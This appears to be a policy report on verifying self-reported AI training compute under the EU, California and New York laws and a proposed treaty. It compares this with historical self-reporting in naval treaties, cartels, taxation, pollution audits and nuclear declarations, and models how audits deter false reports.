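Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The first method gives 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company uses 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, for 35 days (3.02 million seconds) at 40 percent utilisation. The second method gives 10,000 × (3.02 × 10⁶) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40, which is also 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

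A regulator that receives both sets of figures can check whether they agree, but agreement is weak evidence because the company supplies every number in both formulas.

The first formula also works only for dense models, in which every parameter helps process every token. If a model uses a tenth of its parameters for each token, entering the full parameter count overstates the compute tenfold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, discusses the difficulty of estimating compute for complex designs and the need for standard methods.

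Developers also have to decide which compute to count. The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a company generates 100 private training examples with an AI model and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs are used to train the new one. A company could therefore use 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a parent and correctly report 3 × 10²⁴ for a smaller model trained on its outputs.

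### Why limit compute, and what does it miss?

Compute combines the size of a model with the amount of data it learns from, and neither is a good guide alone. In the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, while one with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens took only 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

Developers can also estimate the figure before a large training run begins, because they have to reserve the chips in advance, whereas they can test a model's abilities only after training it. Large runs also need physical equipment that others can look for. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that a limit on compute is practical to verify because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development needs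 thousands of them.

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. One reason is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If that amount halved every year, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP five years from now would match one trained with 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. A fixed limit would then permit more capable models every year. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some research into algorithms, although it is much harder to measure than chips.

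Developers also keep training a model after the initial run, for example by rewarding it for correct answers, so a figure for the initial run alone can quickly become outdated. If a company used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on that run and 2 × 10²⁴ on later training, the total would pass 10²⁵ only during the later training. The Commission therefore expects companies to keep counting compute throughout a model's life.

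The training total excludes compute used when people run the model. Many models can work through a problem at length before they answer. The 200-billion-parameter model in the example needs about 4 × 10¹¹ operations to produce one token. If it writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 100, it uses a thousand times as much compute on the question and may answer it better, but its training figure stays the same.

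A rival that learns the other side's training-compute figure knows roughly how large an effort that side has made, but not what the resulting model can do. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even if inspectors could prove that a model stayed below a limit, somebody would still have to show that the limit addresses the danger.

### What developers must report

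By December 2026, the European Union, California and New York had passed laws that use a compute threshold. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | more than 10²⁵ FLOP | more than 10²⁶ operations | more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Must developers report their compute? | yes, to the Commission | no | not in the listed items, but the regulator can ask for more |
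| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Enforceable from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

None of these laws limits how much compute a company may use for training. A company that passes the threshold takes on extra duties, but if it fulfils them, it may train a model ten times as large.

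Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Under the Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding, providers should estimate the training compute before the main training run starts. The notification must state the compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it.

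The guidelines accept an estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. A report of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore mean a true total anywhere from 8.4 × 10²⁴ to 1.56 × 10²⁵. The margin matters most just below the threshold. A company that estimates 8 × 10²⁴ has no threshold crossing to report, but its true total could be 1.04 × 10²⁵ even if its estimate is honest.

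These duties began on 2 August 2025, but companies whose models were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a recall and impose fines, including for failing to notify. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August and also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

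California's law has a higher threshold and requires less disclosure. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the text, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer releasing such a model must publish a report with items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but the required items do not include training compute.

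Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. Only these developers face the fines, and the maximum of $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of their annual revenue, compared with 3 percent in the EU. They may remove trade secrets from the published versions, but must describe what they removed and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

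By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. When it does, it must consider whether people other than the developer could verify who is covered.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, an amendment that brought it close to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The amended law also defines large developers by revenue instead of compute.

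The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires large developers to file a statement with a state office at least every two years. The statement must list the developer's owners, addresses and contacts. The office can demand further information, which could include compute, and can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information.

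A rival would learn little from these reports. The Commission must protect trade secrets in the information it collects. In California, a company that publishes the required report for a frontier model reveals that it used more than 10²⁶ operations, but the actual figure could be 1.1 × 10²⁶ or 10²⁷.

The report may also come late. In the worked example, training takes 35 days. If the company completes its estimate on the first day and takes the full two weeks to notify the Commission, only three weeks of training remain. California's report is due when the developer releases the model, which may be months after training ends. If the response window is short, a truthful report at that stage would not help a rival.

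The EU duty applies only to companies and public bodies that place a model on the EU market. A government that trained a model only for its own military would not have to report it, although that is the kind of project a rival would most want to know about.

### A treaty that would cap training

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

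The treaty's prohibition starts at a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of the California and New York threshold. The company in the example, with its 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP training run, would have to notify the Commission but would have no duties for this model under either state's law. The run would be 12 times the treaty's limit.

Under the proposal, coalition members would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and give inspectors continuing physical access to them, so monitoring would not rely on developers to report their own compute. Nobody could keep more than about 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. At 40 percent utilisation, 16 H100s would need five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, where the prohibition begins, but only 18 days to reach the lower threshold of 10²². The chip limit therefore makes the prohibition much harder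 to evade than the lower threshold.

Scher and colleagues think their proposed treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but that advances in AI would weaken it. They acknowledge that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

### What outsiders can estimate

Outsiders can apply the same two formulas if a developer publishes enough about its model or its chips. The research group Epoch AI collects such estimates for notable models. Scher and colleagues used Epoch's data to plot training compute over recent years, but could label only some of the models because there is too little public information to estimate the others confidently.

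Suppose an analyst knows that the company in the example used 10,000 H100s for 35 days, but knows only that utilisation was between 30 and 50 percent. The estimate then runs from 9 × 10²⁴ to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the analyst cannot tell whether the company has passed the EU threshold. If the number of chips is also uncertain by a factor of two either way, the range widens to between 4.5 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

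An estimate this rough can still expose a large lie. If the company reported 10²⁴ FLOP, that figure would fall outside even the wider range, but a report of 9 × 10²⁴ would be consistent with all the evidence. Outside estimates are therefore better at detecting large violations of a cap than small ones, and only for projects that outsiders know about.

### Declared and undeclared compute

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that a developer's declared uses of compute took place as described, and that it has made no large undeclared uses. Confirming the declared uses does not rule out undeclared ones, since a developer can report one training run accurately and omit another.

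Inspectors could check a declared run by repeating part of it. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors would then start from one copy, train it with the declared data and code, and see whether they arrived at the next copy. They would do this on computers that both sides trust, to protect the developer's secrets. Baker and colleagues warn that researchers still have to develop tests that detect data and code designed to fool such a check.

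Undeclared compute could be in a data centre that inspectors know about or in one they do not. At a known site, they can compare the declared work with what the chips could have done. At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform about 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. If the company declares 1.2 × 10²⁵ for training and 10²⁶ for serving customers, 1.3 × 10²⁵ is unexplained, enough for another training run of the same size. But if the inspectors' estimate of the total is off by 10 percent, the error is almost as large as the unexplained amount. Power meters and similar sensors could reduce that error.

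Finding unknown sites is a different problem because there is no declaration to check. States can conceal large training runs, and *How to Catch a GPU* concluded that monitors could not fully rule out hidden sites with computing power equivalent to 10,000 H100s. At the speed in the example, a site of that size would exceed the proposed treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days.

Baker and colleagues, who reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts, describe six sources of evidence:

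- security features inside the chips that record what they have done
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- each state's own intelligence services

They call these sources largely independent, so a violator would have to deceive several of them at once. The three that rely on people need little new technology, but their effectiveness is unclear. How well a whistleblower programme works, for instance, depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. The three technical methods could eventually give more precise evidence, but a determined state could probably get around them until researchers solve several open problems. Some chips might also need replacing.

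Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually become confident in each other's compliance, but they base this on what engineers could build rather than on a system that has worked. They study training runs that use thousands of chips for several months, so their conclusion may not apply to smaller runs that become dangerous as algorithms improve. Thorough verification could also expose models, data and code, creating the same conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control.

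### An outside check on Anthropic's own report

Self-reports about AI also cover things other than compute. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a risk report in which it estimated that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had access to a private version of the report and other internal data.

Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate of the speed-up just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

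METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but found that those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Because Anthropic's own estimate was so close to two, its public statement could be literally true and still mislead readers. A reported compute figure just below 10²⁵ FLOP could mislead in the same way.

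METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that an outsider with access can improve on a self-report, but the public could not repeat the check. The reviewers disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, which the company said it did to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. A rival would have to trust METR's judgement, which METR could make only because Anthropic had let it see the data.

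## How have self-declared limits held up in other fields?

Navies, nuclear states, price-fixing companies, taxpayers and factories have all reported on their own compliance. Outsiders later found out how truthful most of these reports were, but the evidence on price-fixing companies mainly shows how they checked on one another.

### Warship tonnage between the wars

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and cruisers to 10,000. The Battleship Bismarck Website's *Bismarck Weights* explains that these limits applied to "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew, ammunition and stores, but without fuel or reserve boiler water. In a 1937 agreement, Britain and Germany promised to tell each other their building plans every year, and to give details of each large ship at least four months before work on it began. Neither could inspect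 the other's ships, and although spies could count battleships, as Coe and Vaynman note, they could not measure their displacement.

Harvard Law School Library's *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships* (1938) reproduces a memorandum in which the German navy listed the true weights of its battleships beside the weights it had given Britain. The first two rows of the table come from that list.

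| Ship | Declared tons | Actual tons | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharnhorst, German battleship | 26,000 | 31,300 | 20% |
| Bismarck, German battleship | 35,000 | 41,700 | 19% |
| Prinz Eugen, German heavy cruiser | 10,000 | about 14,000 | about 40% |
| Gorizia, Italian heavy cruiser | 10,000 | 11,712 | 17% |

The memorandum gives three figures Germany could declare for a still larger ship, planned at 56,200 tons. They range from 43,000 to 46,850 tons. It advises against declaring more than Britain, Russia or Japan would probably publish, so that nobody could blame Germany for an arms race.

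Admiral Erich Raeder, who had commanded the navy, did not dispute the violation at his trial in 1946. He attributed the extra weight to internal walls that made the ships harder to sink, and maintained that Germany stayed within its total battleship allowance until the war (*Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials*, Battleship Bismarck Website). The memorandum supports him on the total, since the four new battleships actually weighed 146,000 tons together and three older armoured ships nominally added 30,000, which is less than the 183,750 tons Germany was allowed.

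The 1937 agreement also let either country exceed the limit on a single ship if its security required this, as long as it told the other country. Germany could probably have built the same ships openly, but Britain would then have had a chance to match them.

A state that understates a ship's weight has to falsify related figures too. Germany also understated how deep the Bismarck sat in the water, declaring 7.9 metres instead of 8.69. If displacement fell in proportion to depth, a ship of the same length and beam at the declared depth would still have weighed about 37,900 tons. The false depth therefore hid little more than half of the excess weight, and a suspicious naval architect might have noticed the rest.

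British ministers repeated the German figures. In December 1936, the First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament of "official information" that Germany was building two battleships of 26,000 tons (Hansard, 1936). After British ships sank the Bismarck in May 1941, most of the survivors questioned still insisted that the ship displaced 35,000 tons, according to the Admiralty's *German Battleship Bismarck* (1941). One prisoner thought that the German authorities had left stores and half of the ammunition out of that figure. The Admiralty estimated that the ship weighed nearly 50,000 tons fully loaded. That was about right, but it included fuel, so it could not be compared directly with the treaty limit. The same report still described the Prinz Eugen as a 10,000-ton cruiser. The Allies got proof of the true weights only when they captured the German navy's files at the end of the war.

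Britain learned about the Gorizia much sooner, and by chance. In August 1936 an explosion in a fuel tank forced the cruiser into Gibraltar for repairs. British officials examined it in dry dock and concluded that it was over the limit, but Britain made no formal complaint.

Countries reacted more strongly to a refusal to report than to false reports. The London naval treaty of 1936 allowed its members to exceed its limits if a country outside the treaty did (Naval Gazing, 2019). Early in 1938, Japan, which had not signed, refused to say whether it was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons. Britain, France and the United States responded by raising their own limit to 45,000 tons. They still underestimated Japan, whose new battleships displaced about 65,000 tons.

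This was a true arms race, between states with no enforcer above them. The Bismarck took four years to build, so Britain would have had time to respond if it had known the truth. A better inspection system could have made a difference, provided Britain was willing to act on what it found.

### Cartel sales

Companies that fix prices illegally cannot ask a court to enforce their agreement, so they face much the same problem as sovereign states. In the 1990s, the makers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, agreed on prices and a sales quota for each company. Each company negotiated prices privately with its industrial customers, which made secret discounts hard to detect. The companies therefore reported their sales to one another and compared them with the quotas.

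*Collusion under monitoring of sales* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2007) quotes recordings of the cartel's meetings. At a meeting in January 1995, an Archer Daniels Midland executive reported that his company had sold 68,334 tons in the past year, 2 percent over its target of 67,000.

A cartel member can sell too much because it has secretly cut its price or because customers happened to prefer it. Harrington and Skrzypacz show that in many such markets a cartel cannot deter price cuts by punishing all its members together. Suppose two companies share a market of fixed size and start a price war whenever either one's share exceeds 70 percent. At equal prices, each company has a 10 percent chance of passing that mark. If A cuts its price slightly, its chance might rise to 11 percent, but B's falls to 9 percent. The chance of a price war stays at 20 percent (p equals q, in the terms used for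 alarms), so cheating adds no risk for A. The result is exact only for small price cuts and fixed total demand, but it nearly holds when total demand responds little to price.

Cartels can avoid this problem by making companies that sold too much compensate those that sold too little. Members of the citric acid and sodium gluconate cartels did this by buying from one another. Under this arrangement, a company that cuts its price is more likely to pay compensation and less likely to receive it. Because the money stays within the cartel, a chance fluctuation in sales does not start a price war that hurts every member. Two countries could similarly exchange trade concessions after an alarm.

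Compensation also gives a company a reason to understate its sales. The citric acid cartel hired an international accounting firm to audit its members' reports. For the lysine cartel, Harrington and Skrzypacz found only that members behaved as if the reported figures were accurate. They left open why companies would tell the truth, a question they took up in later work.

The lysine cartel collapsed after the FBI raided Archer Daniels Midland in June 1995, not because its members cheated. Mark Whitacre, an executive who attended the cartel's meetings, had been secretly recording them for the FBI. The company later paid a $100 million fine for its part in the lysine and citric acid cartels. The recordings are unusually direct evidence of how rivals police each other, but they contain companies' reported sales, not their actual sales. Historians also know most about the cartels that prosecutors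 caught, which may not be typical.

Of the three cases outside arms control, this one is the most like an arms race, because rivals had to monitor and punish one another without outside help. The stakes were very different, though. A company that sells too much lysine one year can compensate its rivals the next, but a state with a decisive military lead may have no reason to give it up.

### Income tax in Denmark

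Danish employers report wages directly to the tax agency, and banks report interest. The agency enters these figures on each taxpayer's return. Taxpayers must add income that nobody else reports, such as the profits of a small business.

In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) worked with the tax agency to measure how honestly people reported each kind of income. They drew a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers and randomly chose half for a thorough audit of their 2006 returns, leaving the other half unaudited. The next year, the agency sent letters to randomly chosen employees in both halves. Some letters said the recipient would certainly be audited, others said the chance was 50 percent, and a comparison group got no letter.

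According to the 2010 working paper on the experiment, people evaded tax on 0.3 percent of income that a third party had reported and 37 percent of income that no third party had reported. Third parties had reported about 95 percent of all income, which implies that people evaded tax on about 2 percent of income overall. Nearly nine-tenths of that evasion came from the 5 percent that third parties had not reported.

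The real difference is probably larger, because the audits are more likely to have missed evasion on self-reported income. Auditors can easily compare a return with an employer's report, but they may never find a cash payment that left no record.

Kleven and colleagues found that how income reached the tax agency predicted evasion far better than personal characteristics did, which suggests that people who earn self-reported income aren't simply less honest. Taxpayers who understated their business income generally left their employer-reported wages unchanged. Higher marginal tax rates, which increase the gain from evasion, had only a small effect on it.

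The threat of detection also changed behaviour. People who had been audited reported more of their own income the following year. The letters had a similar effect, which was larger when the stated chance of an audit was 100 percent than when it was 50 percent.

This is much stronger evidence than the history of a single treaty, because audits were assigned at random. But the Danish state can compel taxpayers to open their books and pay what they owe, and one taxpayer's evasion does not threaten another's survival. Employers also have reasons to report wages accurately, since they deduct wages from their profits and their employees know what they earn. The nearest equivalent in an arms agreement would be a supplier that the government neither owns nor can intimidate, and whose sales records show what the government bought.

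### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires certain factories to commission a yearly audit of their air and water pollution. Until the experiment, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who sent the results to the state regulator. An auditor who reported too many violations risked losing customers.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the regulator for two years and divided 473 factories at random into two groups. Factories in one group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. In the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of these auditors' measurements soon afterwards, without warning. In the second year, the auditors also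 earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit on airborne particles, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the difference did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

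These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a compromised auditor weakens deterrence. If all the reported violations were real, the old system found only 12 percent of violators. With the running payoffs, a detection probability of 0.12 and no false alarms, it would take a penalty of 5.9 to deter a country from racing while its rival restrains. That is more than the 5 that a country has to lose in total in Gan's payoffs. If the new system cut false reports about particles by the same 80 percent, it would find about 82 percent of violators, and a penalty of 0.85 would be enough.

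Factories in the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about 28 percent, compared with the others. The reductions came mostly from the worst polluters, which were also the most likely to face severe penalties such as closure. In 2015 the regulator changed its rules to assign auditors at random.

The experiment simultaneously changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. The regulator's response also mattered. In a second experiment in Gujarat, published in 2018 as *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo and colleagues roughly doubled how often inspectors visited some of the factories, but this had little effect on average pollution. The regulator already tended to send inspectors to the worst polluters, and the extra visits, which the researchers assigned at random, mostly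 uncovered violations too small for it to punish.

Like the Danish tax agency, Gujarat's regulator had legal power over those it monitored. The factories were not competing to pollute more, either. The auditors' behaviour is the part of the experiment that applies best to an arms agreement, because a government that could choose and pay its own inspectors would have the same influence over them as the factories had over their auditors.

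### Nuclear declarations

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992. That May, it declared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990, far less than the several kilograms needed for a bomb.

Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the plant and collected samples of nuclear waste. They could estimate when plutonium had been separated because one of its forms, plutonium-241, decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years, and chemical separation removes the americium already there. One year after separation, there are about 5 atoms of americium for every 100 remaining atoms of plutonium-241, and after three years there are about 16. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times, in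 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste that had supposedly come from producing it.

American satellite photographs then revealed two sites that appeared to store nuclear waste. North Korea had not declared them as such and had tried to disguise them. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty.

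The inspectors had exposed a false declaration in less than a year, but they could not tell how much plutonium was missing. US intelligence thought it might be enough for one or two bombs. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two new reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. In response to this case and Iraq's hidden weapons programme, the IAEA adopted a model agreement in 1997 that gives inspectors wider access and lets them take samples at more places, though each state decides whether to accept it.

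The United States and the Soviet Union were more cautious about what they agreed to limit. Daley recounts that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismic data could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to settle doubtful cases. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests.

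Later agreements relied on evidence that each side could collect for itself. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examined 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 arms treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. Ten clauses forbade interference with the other side's satellites and similar means of surveillance, and seven forbade concealment. All 17 were in treaties between two countries. Under SALT I, the United States relied on its own count of Soviet missiles, and the Soviet Union did not agree to state its own numbers until the SALT II treaty of 1979.

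The 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles combined declarations with inspections. Each side listed its missiles and their locations, and the other side's inspectors visited the listed sites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. By mid-1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

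The Soviet lists still left out some missiles. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23 missiles, a type banned by the treaty, and Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have them too. The Soviet Union replied that it had transferred these missiles before signing and no longer owned them. The United States accused it of bad faith but stayed in the treaty. Inspectors could verify the missiles at listed sites but had no right to search elsewhere.

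The Soviet Union also gave a false account of a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards, because a radar deep inland could help guide a missile defence. American satellites spotted the building in 1983. Moscow claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, but its location and direction suited early warning. The United States refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and the Soviet Union agreed to demolish the radar.

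### What made declarations reliable

The same party often reported truthfully in one setting and falsely in another. Danish taxpayers reported their wages truthfully but understated their business income, and auditors in Gujarat changed their readings according to who paid them. The Soviet Union let Americans check its missile factory while it was misrepresenting its radar. Past honesty is therefore a poor guide to whether a party will report truthfully about something nobody else can check.

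Independent evidence helps most when the party making the declaration cannot predict it. North Korea expected inspectors, but it probably did not expect them to date its plutonium from a smear of dust. Germany knew that British observers could see its battleships' length and beam, and it falsified only figures that were harder to observe from outside.

The cartel and the factories both hired their own auditors, but they had different incentives and so could be expected to get different results. A Gujarati factory hired an auditor to satisfy a regulator, and neither the factory nor the auditor gained from an accurate report. The citric acid companies jointly hired an accounting firm because each wanted to know whether the others were cheating. An auditor who answers to two rivals has less reason to favour either, although both rivals might still prefer to hide a shared violation from the public.

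Even conclusive evidence has little effect if nobody wants to act on it. When British officials examined the Gorizia, Britain was trying to repair its relations with Italy after the war in Ethiopia, which may explain its silence. The United States had more leverage over the radar, because the Soviet Union wanted the next treaty. The IAEA could only refer North Korea to the UN Security Council, where China opposed sanctions. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have tended not to demand special inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator.

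The two experiments measure these effects best, but both took place under a government that could enforce its rules. The naval and nuclear cases had no such authority, and nobody can observe how they would have gone under a different inspection system. They make it plausible that better evidence would also restrain rival states, but they can't be used to measure by how much.

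## Does deterrence still make restraint dominant when training compute is self-reported?

Suppose two countries have capped training compute, and each reports the size of its largest training run in every period. If nobody checks the reports, a country that has broken the cap can file the same figure as one that has kept to it. Any penalty rule based on the reports then applies equally to both, so the detection probability p equals the false-alarm probability q. Racing therefore adds (p − q)F = 0 to a country's expected penalty, however large the penalty F is, and remains the dominant strategy. Leaving punishment to the rival doesn't help either, because a violation doesn't make an alarm more likely.

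*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) proves a similar result for agencies that score people partly on what they say about themselves. Without audits, people have a reason to lie unless the score ignores everything they report.

Unchecked reports are weak evidence even in a stag hunt, where both sides prefer mutual restraint. With T lowered to 2.2, a country that plans to race gets 2.2 if its rival believes its promise of restraint and restrains, but 1.0 if the rival races too. It therefore promises restraint whatever it plans to do, as the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990. But conversation raised cooperation in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, so people may trust such promises more than they should in theory.

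### Adding audits

Now suppose that an inspectorate audits a report with probability a. An audit exposes a violation with probability d and wrongly accuses a compliant country with probability f. Then p = ad and q = af, and the condition for restraint in a game played once becomes

a(d − f)F > T − C.

Suppose a is 0.1, d is 0.6 and f is 0.02. An audit then misses 40 percent of violations, perhaps because the auditors confirm the declared training run but never learn of another one. These values make p 0.06 and q 0.002, so the penalty must exceed 0.7 / 0.058 = 12.1. That is eight times the whole gain from cooperation (1.5) and more than twice the 5 that a country can lose in Gan's payoffs. The main problem is that the enforcer has no penalty that large. Consent is a smaller problem, because compliant countries would lose only 0.02 each on average.

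If the rival carries out the punishment, each finding starts a permanent race. For simplicity, we assume that the inspectorate audits both reports together and publishes the result, and f is the chance of a false finding when both countries comply. At a discount factor of δ = 0.9, a country that cheats once gains 0.7 but faces an expected loss of 0.77, so restraint is barely sustainable. If the inspectorate audits only 5 percent of the time, the expected loss falls to 0.39 and restraint fails. More patient countries, with δ = 0.97, would face an expected loss of 1.36 at the same audit rate and would comply.

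| Audit rate | p | q | Outside penalty needed | δ needed if the rival punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.03 | 0.001 | 24.1 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.06 | 0.002 | 12.1 | 0.89 |
| 25% | 0.15 | 0.005 | 4.8 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.010 | 2.4 | 0.62 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.020 | 1.2 | 0.45 |

The rival can deter cheating at an audit rate of 10 percent by threatening a permanent race. At δ = 0.9, such a race lowers a country's future payoff by 13.3, slightly more than the 12.1 penalty an outside enforcer would need to impose.

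A large enough penalty from an outside enforcer makes restraint dominant, provided that the enforcer punishes both countries if both cheat. The threat of a race, by contrast, only makes restraint an equilibrium, and mutual racing remains another however good the audits are.

The last column also assumes that the rival can still respond usefully after the audit. If a violation becomes decisive within one period, p itself must be at least 0.35 at δ = 0.9. The inspectorate would then have to audit 59 percent of the time.

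It would also have to keep auditing after years without a finding. *Audit the Auditors* (2026) models a related problem, in which a stakeholder can check an auditor's work. If the auditor comes to have more to lose from a failed audit, a stakeholder who decides later how much to check will check less. A stakeholder who commits to a level of checking in advance will check more, and the auditor will work harder as a result. The advantage of inspector leadership therefore also applies to the stakeholder who checks the auditor.

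### An illustration with the EU's fines

For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the EU AI Act's maximum fine of 3 percent is €300 million. With the 10 percent audits above, a false report raises the company's expected fine by 0.058 × €300 million, or €17.4 million, which is about 15 hours of its revenue.

Suppose the company can skip some evaluations and release its model a month earlier by hiding a training run above the EU threshold. If the model adds 5 percent to the company's revenue, the extra month brings in €42 million, more than twice the expected fine. To deter the false report, the Commission would have to audit 24 percent of such reports and always impose the maximum fine.

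All of these figures except the legal maximum are assumptions, and the calculation treats the extra revenue as pure profit. It also leaves out other penalties, such as a recall. If a recall cost the company six months of the model's revenue, the maximum loss would rise to €550 million. At the same audit rate, this would raise the expected penalty to only €32 million.

A law could instead tie the fine to the gain from the violation. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of China's export-control authority, which fines companies between five and ten times the turnover from an unlicensed export. If a compute regulator could fine companies ten times what they gained from a false report, it would need to audit 17 percent of reports to deter false reports. With a fivefold fine, it would need to audit 34 percent. At an audit rate of 10 percent, the fine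 would have to exceed 17 times the gain.

### Which reports should inspectors audit?

Economists have studied this question since Robert Townsend introduced "costly state verification" in 1979. In his model, a borrower knows how well a project has gone, but the lender must pay to find out. If the lender cannot inspect at random, the best contract is ordinary debt, in which the borrower repays a fixed sum and the lender inspects only when the borrower says it cannot pay. A borrower gains nothing by falsely claiming it can pay, so the lender has no reason to check that claim. Kim Border and Joel Sobel (1987), and Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png (1989), later studied random audits, which can deter lies at lower cost because the lender inspects only some suspicious reports.

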